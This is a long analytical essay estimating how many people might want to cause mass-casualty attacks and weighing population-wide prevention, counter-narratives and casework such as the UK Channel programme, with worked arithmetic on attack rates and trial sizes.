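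Careless answers explain part of the gap. *Mindset to gain* (Fitz, Stecula and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,463 US adults online, and 650 of them (19%) failed an attention check. Careless answers barely change an estimate of a common opinion, but they can make up most of an estimate of a rare one. Wintemute and colleagues offered four answers, from "not willing" to "completely willing". Someone choosing at random would pick one of the top two half the time, so random answers from 3.6% of the sample could have produced the entire 1.8%. Nobody knows the true share of random answers. Their survey firm recruits its panel by post from addresses across the country, and its members are probably more attentive than people in an ordinary online sample, but Wintemute and colleagues still list inattentive and strategic answers among the limits of their findings.

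The Need for Chaos scale is especially vulnerable to this problem. Agreeing with any of its seven statements raises the score, so a person who agrees with everything lands in the High Chaos profile. People in the Medium Chaos profile mostly chose answers near the midpoint, and in the United States and Britain they tended to admit that they do not take surveys seriously. Arceneaux and colleagues mostly set that group aside. Petersen and colleagues tried to correct for automatic agreement by adding two statements in favour of order, and the spread of scores hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who agrees with everything still scores high on seven of the nine statements. Bertrams and Krispenz also suspect that the two added statements measure a lack of interest in order rather than a need for chaos.

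Sincere answers can also mislead, because respondents can interpret the questions very differently. The objectives that Wintemute and colleagues listed included stopping an election from being stolen and reinforcing the police, so one respondent may have pictured a civil war and another an officer making a lawful arrest. Fitz and colleagues cite 2022 work by Westwood and others showing that surveys often overstate support for political violence when their questions are abstract or ambiguous.

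Experiments by Fitz and colleagues add a further reason for doubt. They asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with six million jobs at stake. People with a high need for chaos leaned towards the gamble when the choice was about saving jobs, but towards the certain option when it was about losing them. Someone who really wanted destruction would presumably have gambled both times, hoping for the worst result. Fitz and colleagues conclude that people's stated feelings are not enough to predict their decisions. Nobody has yet shown that people who score high on the need for chaos scale go on to commit violence.

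### From opinions to violence

Even people who sincerely support violence rarely commit any. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe this with a model of two pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions (set out in Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*). Low on the opinion pyramid are people who sympathise with a violent cause. A smaller number justify the violence, and a few at the top feel a personal moral duty to act. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activism and illegal political acts, to terrorism. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, but the model does not assume that moving up one causes a person to move up the other. Even among those who feel a duty to act, most never do.

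Wolfowicz and colleagues, citing McCauley and Moskalenko, state that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs will ever engage in radical violence. This is an upper limit, and its usefulness depends on who counts as radical. If the term covered everyone who thinks violence is usually or always justified for at least one objective, 1% would be 950,000 American adults, which is useless as an estimate of future attackers.

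A narrower group gives a much lower rate. Suppose 50 people a year kill for political reasons in the United States, which is probably too high for most recent years. Over 50 years that would make 2,500 killers, or about one for every 2,000 adults who now say they are very or completely willing to kill for a political objective. Most of those killers would kill one or two people, so the rate for mass harm would be even lower.

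### People who attacked alone

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone. Nearly all were men, but they otherwise fit no single profile. Social isolation was common but far from universal. They rarely acted on impulse, and in most cases other people knew beforehand about their grievance, their beliefs or their intention to attack. The FBI's *Lone Offender* study (2019), which covered 52 people who attacked in the United States between 1972 and 2015, also found no single profile, and people close to the attackers had often noticed worrying behaviour.

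Newer research also covers attackers without a political cause. Brooks and Barry-Walsh (2022), in *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence*, cite a study of US active shooters in which 79% acted on a grievance. About half of those grievances concerned personal relationships or treatment at work. The shooters had faced an average of 3.6 sources of serious stress in the year before the attack. In a larger sample of 377 lone and mass attackers, 81% showed signs of pathological fixation, meaning a preoccupation with a person, cause or idea so intense that it damages the rest of someone's life. These findings describe attackers well but do little to identify them in advance, because many people who never attack anyone also have grievances and stressful years.

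Terrorists in general do not seem unusually likely to be mentally ill. *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (Sarma, Carthy and Cox, 2022) combines 73 samples containing 13,648 people involved in terrorism. In the 18 samples with data on diagnoses, 17.4% of people had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point, compared with an estimated 29% of the general population. Rates may be higher among people who act alone. In one European sample of lone attackers, 25% had a diagnosis and 37% showed some indication of mental illness. However, Sarma and colleagues rated every study as having a high risk of bias, and many relied on news and court reports, which can easily miss a diagnosis.

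### Terrorists, school attackers and workplace attackers

Two stabbings in New Zealand in 2021 illustrate why many researchers now study lone attackers as one group. In May, Luke Lambert took knives from a supermarket shelf in Dunedin and wounded four people. In September, Ahamed Samsudeen did much the same in Auckland and wounded seven. Officials called only the second attack terrorism, because Samsudeen supported Islamic State. Yet both men had histories of loss or trauma, and Samsudeen had no known connection to a jihadist network. Brooks and Barry-Walsh argue that separating terrorism from other attacks hides what the attackers have in common. They prefer to call all such attacks lone-actor grievance-fuelled violence, though they admit that the category's boundaries are unclear.

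*The role of grievance in fatal family violence* (Cooper, Pathé and McEwan, 2022) summarises about a decade of comparisons that mostly support this view. Lone terrorists and people who killed at schools or workplaces had often gone through a crisis before the attack. US active shooters with and without an ideology had very similar personal backgrounds and differed mainly in how they prepared and carried out their attacks. Grievances against women are also common across types of attacker. By one count, almost half of US public mass shooters between 1966 and 2020 had a known history of violence against women.

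The evidence that attackers share a sense of grievance is partly circular, however. Cooper and colleagues reviewed 102 published cases of homicide, and for ten school killings they assumed a grievance because similar killers had one. Of the 64 killers who targeted people outside their families, 40 attacked schools and only 11 were classed under terrorism, ideology or hate. The real proportions could be quite different, because the review includes only cases that other researchers chose to write up.

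How these attacks ended is more useful for estimating the pool. The case studies record what happened to 53 of the 64 attackers, of whom 29 killed themselves at the scene and four died there in other ways. Many lone attackers therefore fit one half of Bostrom's description of the apocalyptic residual, because they are willing to die. That doesn't show they fit the other half, a willingness to destroy civilisation. Nearly nine in ten of those whose method is known used guns, and many people who attack a school or workplace have a quarrel with that particular place.

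So the shared category helps identify people who may kill tens, because it draws attention to crises and grievances that a search for extremist beliefs would miss. It helps much less in judging who would use a weapon that kills thousands, because that depends more on attackers' differing aims than on the troubles they share.

### Attackers with little or no ideology

In July 2024 a teenager stabbed 11 children and two adults at a children's dance class in Southport, England, killing three girls. He had been referred to government prevention programmes three times. He had no coherent ideology, and the prime minister, Keir Starmer, later described a growing threat from loners who seemed "fixated on violence for its own sake". The attacker also pleaded guilty to producing ricin, a non-contagious poison that he did not use in the attack.

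*Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* (Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) treats Southport as part of a wider change. Lone attackers increasingly combine fragments of different beliefs, which some researchers call "salad bar extremism", and some seem fixated on violence and gore more than on any cause. Australia's domestic intelligence agency has dropped the labels "left-wing" and "right-wing" extremism as no longer fit for purpose. The evidence for a rise in such attackers comes largely from the judgements of security agencies and practitioners, who may also have become more willing to record a motive as mixed or absent. The paper analyses publications about extreme beliefs rather than a count of attacks, so it cannot establish how large the rise is.

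A shift toward attackers with no political cause, if there is one, could either raise or lower the risk of very large attacks. It could raise the risk because someone with a political aim usually has people he wants to protect or win over, and a contagious disease would kill them too. A person who wants only death has no such reason to hold back. It could lower the risk because a cause can sustain years of effort and attract skilled helpers, and an isolated teenager without one may have neither the patience nor the help.

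### How many would want thousands or millions dead

No survey has asked a representative sample of people whether they would kill thousands if they could, and the answers would be hard to believe. Death tolls are an imperfect guide to what attackers wanted. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 had planted bombs that would have killed many more people than their guns did, but the bombs failed. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which people had, or tried to get, a much deadlier weapon.

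Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest example of a group with both the intent to cause mass harm and the money to attempt it. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalypse was coming. The cult had thousands of followers, great wealth and members with scientific training, and it worked on biological and chemical weapons for several years. Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and describe a long series of failures. The cult's attempts to spread disease are not known to have killed anyone. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the Tokyo subway attack. Even the Tokyo attack seems to have been intended to disrupt an expected police raid rather than to bring about the end of the world.

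The cult is also evidence against the idea that skilled people almost never want to kill. Its scientists became willing to work on such weapons only after they had joined a closed group that demanded obedience. Ability and motive may be negatively correlated among people acting alone, as Amodei suggests, but an organisation can combine them by recruiting capable people first and radicalising them later.

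The anthrax letters of 2001 came from someone who had the skill to cause mass harm but apparently did not try to kill as many people as he could. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at a US Army laboratory, sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. Investigators believed he wanted to revive support for a struggling vaccine programme. The first letters, sent to news organisations, told recipients to take penicillin. The later ones, sent to two US senators, contained a more dangerous powder and gave no such advice. If the FBI is right about the motive, the sender used rare expertise and access to a dangerous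 agent mainly to frighten the country.

There are so few cases that estimates of the number of would-be attackers on this scale are close to guesses. Bostrom's suggestion for the apocalyptic residual comes to over 8,000 people worldwide. If we took the High Chaos profile at face value and assumed that 5% of humanity fits it, the figure would be about 400 million. Bostrom's number is much more believable, but it is based on his judgement rather than a count.

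### What the rarity of past attempts shows

Some writers on biological risk argue that many people would try to cause a catastrophe if they had the technology. One objection is that hardly anyone has tried, but the strength of this objection depends on how hard the attack is.

Attacks that kill tens of people are rare in good part because few people want to carry them out. Most American adults could get a gun, and crowded places are everywhere, yet in most years there are only a handful of public shootings that kill four or more people. So lack of ability holds back few would-be attackers of this kind. The number of would-be attackers is roughly the number of attempts a year divided by the chance that each of them makes one. If there are 20 serious attempts a year, counting those that fail or that the police prevent, and each would-be attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of trying in a given year,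 there are 400 would-be attackers. If the chance is 1 in 500, there are 10,000. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the millions that the surveys suggest.

Attacks that would kill millions are different, because almost nobody could have carried one out. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has the skills and access for such an attack, and that people who want to carry one out are as likely as anyone else to have them. A worldwide pool of 8,000 would-be attackers would then include, on average, 0.8 people capable of it. Decades without a serious attempt would be unsurprising, and would be almost no evidence about whether the would-be attackers who lack the skills or access exist.

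The same assumptions do rule out much larger pools. If 400 million people truly wanted humanity to die, 40,000 of them would be capable of acting, and it would be very hard to explain why none had. A pool of eight million would include 800 capable people. Their inactivity could still be explained, for example by a strong negative correlation between skill and motive, fear of infection, or a belief that the attack would fail. The historical record is therefore easily consistent with a pool of thousands, but consistent with a pool of millions only if something like this has held back the most capable members.

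The record is also incomplete. Governments may keep foiled plots secret, and a failed attempt may leave no trace, as some of Aum Shinrikyo's nearly did. People also tend to form ambitions around what seems possible. Someone who wants to kill as many people as he can may plan a shooting because he assumes that spreading a disease is beyond him. Datasets on lone attackers would record him as an ordinary gunman, though he is also a potential perpetrator of far larger attacks.

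This limits what we can infer from the rarity of past attacks about a world with more capable AI. If AI raised the share of people able to carry out such an attack from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the pool of 8,000 would contain 80 capable people instead of 0.8, even if no one new wanted to do harm. Some of the 80 would still give up during months of difficult work, but lack of know-how would no longer keep attempts as rare as they have been.

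## Reducing grievances across a population

If AI enables more would-be attackers to cause serious harm, one response is to reduce the number of people who become would-be attackers. Primary prevention attempts this without knowing who would otherwise have become one. A government might try to reduce discrimination, unemployment or isolation across a country, have schools teach every pupil to recognise extremist propaganda, or discourage news coverage that makes killers famous. The reasoning is that if fewer people feel wronged, humiliated or alone, fewer will be drawn to violence.

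A programme to reduce grievances can prevent attacks only if it improves people's circumstances and the improvement makes them feel less wronged. Feeling less wronged must then make them less likely to support violence, and the people whose views change must include some who would otherwise have attacked. Most of the research concerns the connection between feeling wronged and supporting violence. Very little of it examines whether people go on to attack.

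### What people who support violence have in common

The review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, which also described the two pyramids of opinion and action, combined 127 studies from 20 democratic countries. The studies contained 206 samples and gave 1,302 effect sizes, which are estimates of how strongly a factor is associated with an outcome. The review covers three outcomes: attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence), intentions (being willing to take part in it) and behaviour (having taken part).

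Estimates were smallest for social background, such as income and education, and mostly larger for experiences and political attitudes. They were largest for psychological traits and for factors that also predict ordinary crime. The table gives some of the correlations. A dash means the review has no estimate, and an asterisk means the result could easily be due to chance.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
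|---|---|---|---|
| More education | −0.07 | −0.03* | −0.04* |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Feeling worse off than other people | 0.11 | 0.14* | – |
| Feeling that one's group is worse off than others | 0.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Attitudes share less than 1% of their variation with perceived injustice and about 6% with low self-control. These weak correlations are compatible with the finding that 79% of US active shooters acted on a grievance, because many peaceful people also have grievances.

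Support for violence correlates more strongly with feeling wronged than with being poor. Its correlation with socioeconomic status is −0.04, compared with 0.15 for perceiving discrimination and 0.08 for having experienced it. A programme could therefore improve people's material conditions without much changing their sense of injustice.

The review's best evidence for trying to reduce grievances is that they are more closely related to intentions than to attitudes. However, 10 of the 13 samples behind the figure of 0.28 for perceived injustice came from research on Islamist violence or on Muslims, so the result may not apply to a loner with no political cause.

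Wolfowicz and colleagues doubt that programmes aimed at attitudes or experiences could reduce risk much, because the estimates for these factors are too small. They think programmes that improve self-control are worth testing, and such programmes have already reduced other kinds of delinquency. Existing programmes against radicalisation mostly try to improve integration instead, and few of them have been properly evaluated.

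Even the larger correlations may not reflect causes. Of the 206 samples, 186 were cross-sectional, meaning that researchers measured everything at one time. Someone may join a violent movement first and learn there to see himself as a victim. Other differences between people can also create a correlation. The average correlation between experienced discrimination and attitudes was 0.09 in simple comparisons but 0.02 in analyses that controlled for other factors. The review does cite some evidence for a causal link from two experiments, in which people who had been excluded by others expressed more willingness to join a radical group and act violently for it.

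The evidence on families has the same weaknesses. In *Is radicalization a family issue?*, Zych and Nasaescu (2022) combined 33 studies with about 148,000 participants. On a scale close to a correlation, radicalisation had an association of 0.26 with having an extremist relative, 0.11 with family conflict and −0.03 with family income and status. They also looked for evaluations of family programmes against radicalisation, but found none that met their criteria after screening more than 86,000 records.

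### How many attacks a broad programme could prevent

Suppose researchers did establish that some factor, such as long-term isolation, causes violence. If a share p of the population has the factor, and it multiplies a person's risk of attacking by R, then:

share of attacks due to the factor = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Suppose 20% of a country's 100 million adults have the factor, and it doubles their yearly risk of carrying out an attack from one in a million to two in a million. The 80 million adults without the factor commit 80 attacks a year and the 20 million with it commit 40, for a total of 120. If nobody had the factor, there would be 100 attacks, so it accounts for 20 of the 120, or about 17%.

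No programme helps everyone. If this one removed the factor from a quarter of the people who had it, those five million people would commit five attacks a year instead of ten, and the national total would fall from 120 to 115, or by about 4%. The programme would have to remove the factor from a million people for each attack it prevented per year.

The share of attacks prevented depends heavily on how much the factor raises the risk. If the factor quadrupled the risk, the same programme would prevent about 9% of attacks. If most of the apparent effect came from something else and the factor raised the risk by only a fifth, the programme would prevent about 1%.

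Shrinking the pool of would-be attackers by 4% reduces expected harm by 4% if the people who leave it are typical. For devastation on Bostrom's scale, the reconstruction of his reasoning gives a reduction of only about 0.6% if the apocalyptic residual is 1,000 people.

### Poverty, education and repression

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians including George W. Bush and Al Gore called for aid and education as a way to end terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, the economists Krueger and Malečková (2003) found little support for this and judged any connection between poverty, education and terrorism to be "indirect, complicated and probably quite weak".

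Some of their evidence comes from a poll of 1,357 Palestinian adults in December 2001, during a period of intense conflict. Majorities in every group supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, and education did not reduce that support. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 68 percentage points among people with more than a secondary education and by 46 points among people who could not read. Support was about 90% among students and 74% among unemployed people.

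People who took part in violence were not especially poor either. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (2002), Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s came overwhelmingly from well-paid occupations. Fighters from the Lebanese group Hezbollah who died in action were at least as likely to come from better-off families as from poor ones.

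Research on hate crimes, which Krueger and Malečková consider closely related to terrorism, shows how easily economic hardship can be falsely linked to violence. A 1933 study found that lynchings of Black people in the American South were more common when cotton prices were low. The correlation disappeared when later researchers accounted for long-term trends, because lynchings had been declining while the economy grew. Lynchings also did not increase during the Great Depression. Hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995 did not follow the unemployment rate, and neither did violence against foreigners across 543 German counties in the early 1990s.

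Krueger and Malečková admit that their data are patchy and mostly from the Middle East, and that a real cause can fail to show up as a correlation. Terrorist groups also choose among their volunteers. One Hamas leader told an aid worker that the group's biggest problem was turning away young men who wanted to carry out suicide attacks. If groups prefer educated volunteers, their members will look well educated even if hardship makes more people volunteer.

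Nobody selects lone actors the way groups select suicide bombers, so the backgrounds of suicide bombers reveal little about whether hardship contributes to attacks by people acting alone. In the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, unemployment had a larger correlation with violent behaviour than with violent attitudes, and the correlation for recently losing a job was 0.37. That figure comes from only two estimates, but it fits the finding that many active shooters were angry about their treatment at work.

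*Income and Terrorism* (Jetter, Mahmood and Stadelmann, 2024) covers 1,527 regions in 75 countries from 1970 to 2014. Terrorism became more common as poor regions grew richer, peaked at an income of about $12,800 per person (in 2005 prices, adjusted for the cost of living) and declined above that. The pattern remained after adjustment for lasting differences between regions. It also held for every ideology, though religious terrorism began to decline at a lower income than left-wing or right-wing terrorism, according to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2023). Economic growth might therefore reduce terrorism in a middle-income country but increase it for a time in a very poor one. These results are about places, so they do not show whether poorer people within a region are more likely to attack.

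Krueger and Malečková think terrorism is mainly a response to political conditions and to long-standing feelings of indignity and frustration. When they compared countries, those with fewer civil liberties produced more international terrorists, and income made little difference once they accounted for civil liberties. The finding is consistent with Ćirković's suggestion that repression creates would-be attackers. But governments also restrict liberties because of terrorism, so comparing countries cannot show which came first.

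Reducing repression does not always reduce violence in the short run. The German attacks were most frequent in the eastern counties furthest from the old border, and the researchers blamed weak policing together with hostility that the Communist government had suppressed. If repression radicalises people, the remedy is political reform, which a prevention programme cannot deliver. A government also has little influence over repression abroad, although people there may be able to use the same AI models.

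### Counter-narratives and inoculation

A message can reach millions of people in a day, much faster than social conditions can change, which usually takes years. A counter-narrative is a message meant to undermine a story that justifies violence, such as the claim that another group intends to destroy one's own. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of such messages. In 11 randomised trials, people who received a counter-narrative scored on average 0.38 standard deviations lower on risk factors for radicalisation than people who did not, a fairly small effect. Seven weaker studies, which tested the same people before and after the message without a control group, found almost no change.

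The risk factors in these trials were mostly fear of another group or hostility towards it. Only three studies measured something closer to violence, and none found an effect. Even these measured only opinions. One asked Americans whether they supported military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked people how far they agreed with extremist statements. Most participants across the review were school or university students. The trials are therefore reasonable evidence that a message can reduce prejudice among students, but not that it can stop someone who is considering murder.

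A message can also backfire. In one trial, participants watched film and TV clips of Muslim characters helping other people. Afterwards they were more willing to have contact with Muslims, but their scores for social stigma rose by 1.68 standard deviations, one of the largest effects in the review. The stigma questions included what most people think of Muslims, so participants may have come to believe that other people were more prejudiced, rather than becoming more prejudiced themselves. A similar approach went better in Israel, where participants learned about Poles who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust, heard from one of the rescuers, and came to see Poles as more similar to themselves. Carthy and colleagues suspect that meeting the rescuer helped more than the story did, and a mass campaign cannot easily reproduce such a meeting.

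Inoculation means warning people, before they encounter extremist messages, that someone will try to persuade them, then presenting and rebutting the arguments they are likely to hear. Schools could teach this to all pupils without singling anyone out. The review includes only one trial of inoculation, in which it reduced conspiratorial and anti-government attitudes by 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.87). The result is promising, but the trial did not measure support for violence.

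*Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (2024) still describes the evidence on violent intent as inconclusive. A year later, researchers planning a new review, *Government‐Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, searched for earlier reviews and found only the one by Carthy and colleagues. A campaign also sends everyone the same message, whereas an AI system can change beliefs in conversation by responding to what a particular person thinks.

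### Publicity and imitation

Other messages may draw people towards violence. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) combined four experimental studies and 49 observational ones. In the experiments, a single exposure to potentially radicalising material had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was 0.13 for people with aggressive personalities. In the observational studies, seeing radical content online correlated at 0.24 with violent attitudes and 0.23 with violent behaviour. Actively engaging with it, for example by posting, correlated at 0.22 and 0.28 respectively.

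Repeated exposure to extremist material may have a larger effect than a single viewing, which would explain the difference between the two kinds of study. But people who already support violence also look for this material, which would produce the same correlations. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the studies as low quality. Given these results, removing extremist material from view might help a little, but preventing occasional accidental exposure would probably achieve almost nothing.

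Studies disagree about whether news of one attack leads to another. Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each mass killing with a gun in the United States raised the chance of another for about 13 days, and that every ten such killings led to at least three more. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek later examined the same period and concluded that the clusters could be due to chance. Imitation over a longer time is harder to count but easier to see in individual cases. Many school attackers, for example, have studied the Columbine shooting.

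News organisations can give attackers less fame by leaving out their names and pictures. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to identify the next attacker. Limiting detail about methods may matter more for attacks with AI, because detailed reports of a near success could encourage would-be attackers who had thought such an attack was beyond them.

### Whether broad prevention is worth the effort

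The best argument for broad prevention is that most of its benefits are unrelated to mass violence. Children who learn self-control get into less trouble of many kinds, and people who find work or friends are better off even if they would never have hurt anyone. If a society funds these programmes for those benefits, any reduction in attacks comes at no extra cost.

Even a small reduction could be valuable if the possible harm is great enough. Given the earlier estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million people, cutting that chance by 4% would avoid nearly 600 expected deaths a year. This assumes the programme would work as well on the people who might cause an epidemic as on other would-be attackers.

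Broad prevention also does not require the authorities to identify dangerous individuals. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that tools which only count risk factors can wrongly label many people and stigmatise whole communities. A programme for everyone avoids both harms, and it can reach people who never tell anyone what they are planning. It no longer avoids them if the authorities call it universal but aim it at one religious or ethnic minority. That group's resentment at being treated as suspects could then add to the grievances the programme was meant to reduce.

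Slow results are a serious problem when AI capabilities change from year to year. A school programme that begins now with ten-year-olds will have little effect on the number of adult attackers for at least a decade. Leaders who want to reduce the risk from the next few generations of AI models would need something faster, even if they also paid for the school programme.

It would also be very hard to tell whether broad prevention had worked. In the illustrative country, attacks fall from 120 a year to 115, but a total of about 120 would normally vary by around 11 from year to year by chance. Researchers comparing the periods before and after the programme would need about 36 years of data on each side for a difference of that size to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. With 20 attacks a year instead of 120, they would need more than 200 years on each side. Evaluators therefore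 measure attitudes or self-control, and have to assume that changes in these lead to fewer attacks.

The most serious doubt is whether social programmes would work on people who want to kill thousands or millions, because the research is about support for political violence and hardly any of it concerns a wish for indiscriminate mass death. It is also not obvious that such programmes would have helped the people who have had the skills for such an attack. Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, had a secure job and a specialist career. AI could make broad prevention more relevant by giving dangerous abilities to the unskilled and isolated people whom these programmes do reach. But if isolation doubled a person's risk of committing a shooting and did not affect whether anyone wanted to release a pathogen, the programme in the example would prevent 4% of shootings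 and leave the risk of a deliberate epidemic unchanged.

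## Deradicalisation and casework with individuals

Casework begins when somebody becomes worried about a particular person. A small group of professionals learns about that person's circumstances and tries to steer them away from violence. Unlike broad prevention, casework can reach only the would-be attackers whom somebody has noticed.

The UK's Channel programme, a well-documented example, is part of Prevent, the government scheme to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Channel mostly works with people who have committed no offence. It uses case management, a method from social work and healthcare in which each client gets an individual plan. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis et al., 2024) divides the method into identification, assessment, planning, delivery, monitoring and exit.

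### One case from referral to exit

Ali Harbi Ali went through all of these stages. His school in south London referred him to Prevent in 2014, when he was 18, and in 2021 he stabbed the MP Sir David Amess to death. Ali chose a single victim, so he was not planning mass harm, but Channel would use the same process for someone who wanted to kill many people. Anderson reviewed the case in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025) as the government's interim Prevent commissioner.

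Once the police decide a referral is suitable for Channel, a counter-terrorism officer assesses how susceptible the person is to radicalisation. The officer in Ali's case had moved from traffic policing that year and described the training as woeful. An earlier review had found that the assessment concentrated on Ali's symptoms and neglected the underlying problems. The police now use an assessment tool that was introduced in September 2024, partly because of this case. In early tests, practitioners using it still differed significantly in how they judged the same factors.

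A panel chaired by the local authority then decides whether to adopt the case. Police, health, education, housing and social services send representatives, and the panel usually meets once a month. If it adopts a case, it asks for consent from the person, or from a parent if the person is under 18, and draws up a support plan. Guidance recommends 30 minutes of discussion per case. Since referrals rose, some panels have cut this to 20 minutes, and Anderson attended one that allowed 10.

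The plan may include mentoring, mental health care, and help with school, work or housing. Mentors, whom Channel calls intervention providers, usually specialise in ideology or theology, and many used to be police officers, social workers or teachers. They normally hold at least four to six sessions. A mentor might discuss a religious argument for violence with the client and explain how other believers read the text it relies on. Ali met his mentor once and hid his beliefs. The police had commissioned further meetings, but none took place.

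Casework often has to address more than ideology. At the panels that Anderson and his deputy observed, even clients with a clear ideology often had mental health problems and troubled families, and lived largely online. Fathers and other male carers were often absent or abusive, and professionals struggled to engage them. A client in crisis may need a psychiatrist or somewhere to live before it is worth trying to discuss their beliefs.

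While working with a client, the mentor reports to the panel, which judges whether the risk has fallen. Clients can deceive both by pretending to cooperate, which practitioners call disguised compliance. Professionals who work on domestic abuse and child protection learn to recognise it, but Anderson found little training in this for Channel's mentors, officers or panel members.

The panel closes a case when it thinks the risk is low enough, and reviews it six and twelve months later. Ali left Channel in April 2015, and a police review in 2016 found no terrorism concerns. That same year, he bought the knife he later used to kill Amess. Anderson thinks many failings followed the decision to offer a mentor, but he doubts that even faultless work would necessarily have prevented a murder several years later.

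People also leave Channel because they refuse consent or seem more dangerous than before. The police may then manage the case themselves with other agencies, so leaving does not always mean the support succeeded.

### How many people Channel reaches

In the year to September 2025, Channel panels adopted 1,810 cases, or 18% of all referrals, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 56% of the people in adopted cases consented to support. That is about 1,000 people, or roughly one for every ten referrals. Children aged 11 to 15 made up 37% of adopted cases.

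Panels had adopted only 512 cases in the year to March 2024. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for Prevent, attributes part of the rise to public awareness after the Southport attack, so the increase is weak evidence that the number of would-be attackers has grown.

Channel has supported over 6,000 people since 2015, according to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026). Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have attacked anyone.

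### A programme for people already involved in terrorism

The UK runs a separate Desistance and Disengagement Programme for people who have already taken part in terrorism. It began in 2016 with offenders on probation and later expanded to prisoners and to people under special restrictions because of suspected terrorist activity. Like Channel, it provides one-to-one mentoring with theological, ideological and practical help. It worked with 199 people in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Factsheet* (2019, since updated).

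Channel is voluntary, but this programme is compulsory for some people. Someone on probation who refuses to attend can be sent back to prison. Compulsion brings in people who would turn down an invitation, including some of the most committed, but it also gives them a strong reason to feign progress. Lewis and colleagues found 11 studies relevant to the choice between compulsory and voluntary work, but the benefits of each remained unclear.

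The research organisation RAND Europe evaluated the programme using 38 cases from 2018 to 2020. It found progress towards rejecting extremist beliefs in 39% of them, or about 15 people, and better attitudes or motivation in 58%. These figures cannot show how many participants would have changed anyway as they got older, served their sentences or lost touch with old friends.

### Why nobody knows how well casework works

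Lewis and colleagues searched for studies in seven languages. None met their standard for judging whether case management reduces radicalisation, which was an experiment or a strong comparison between people who received it and similar people who did not. The 47 studies they included examined how programmes operate, such as how agencies share information and whether mentors win clients' trust. Several found that staff used assessment tools inconsistently. Only five dealt with planning, and they left it unclear whether assessments influence the help a client gets.

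Lewis and colleagues also looked at reviews of casework against other kinds of violence. They found mixed results in a review of mentoring and in another of multisystemic therapy, an intensive treatment that involves a young person's family, school and friends.

Casework may still work, but the lack of good studies means that official success rates deserve suspicion. According to a set of Home Office slides, 90% of people who left Channel in 2022/23 did so with a lower risk of radicalisation. When Anderson asked where the figure came from, the department could not tell him. Even if the figure were properly sourced, some of the people judging the improvement would have provided the support themselves. Clients also tend to enter a programme when their lives are going badly, so many would improve without it.

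Practitioners also disagree about what counts as improvement. A client may keep an extreme belief but lose interest in violence, or learn to sound moderate while still planning an attack. Limited access to records is another obstacle, because the Home Office can see data on a case only once the police refer it to a panel, so it cannot easily follow the people the police turned away.

A randomised trial would give researchers a comparison group, but withholding support from people who might be dangerous would be ethically problematic. Researchers could avoid this by comparing two kinds of support. With either design, attacks are so rare that the trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in their number.

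Suppose one in 1,000 people referred for casework would otherwise carry out an attack, and casework halves this to one in 2,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that would give a false alarm 5% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who attack without and with the programme, they need approximately:

participants in each group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

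The number 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, each group needs about 47,000 people. On average, 47 people in the group without casework would attack, and about 24 in the other. The table compares this trial with a trial of a common outcome, and with one in which only half of those offered casework accept it.

| Share who offend without the programme | Share who offend when offered it | Total participants needed |
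|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 94,000 |
| 1 in 1,000, with half declining the offer | 1 in 1,333 | 440,000 |

Channel has about 1,000 consenting clients a year, so recruiting 94,000 people would take more than 90 years. Researchers would then have to follow them for years, since Ali killed Amess seven years after his referral.

On the same assumptions, one in 1,000 of the 6,000 people Channel has supported would otherwise have attacked, and Channel halved that number from six to three. It would then have prevented three attacks in about a decade. Preventing three attacks that might each have killed several people could easily justify the cost, since all of Prevent takes only about 3% of a counter-terrorism budget of just over £3 billion a year. But, as with broad prevention, it would be impossible to tell from the national figures whether Channel had worked.

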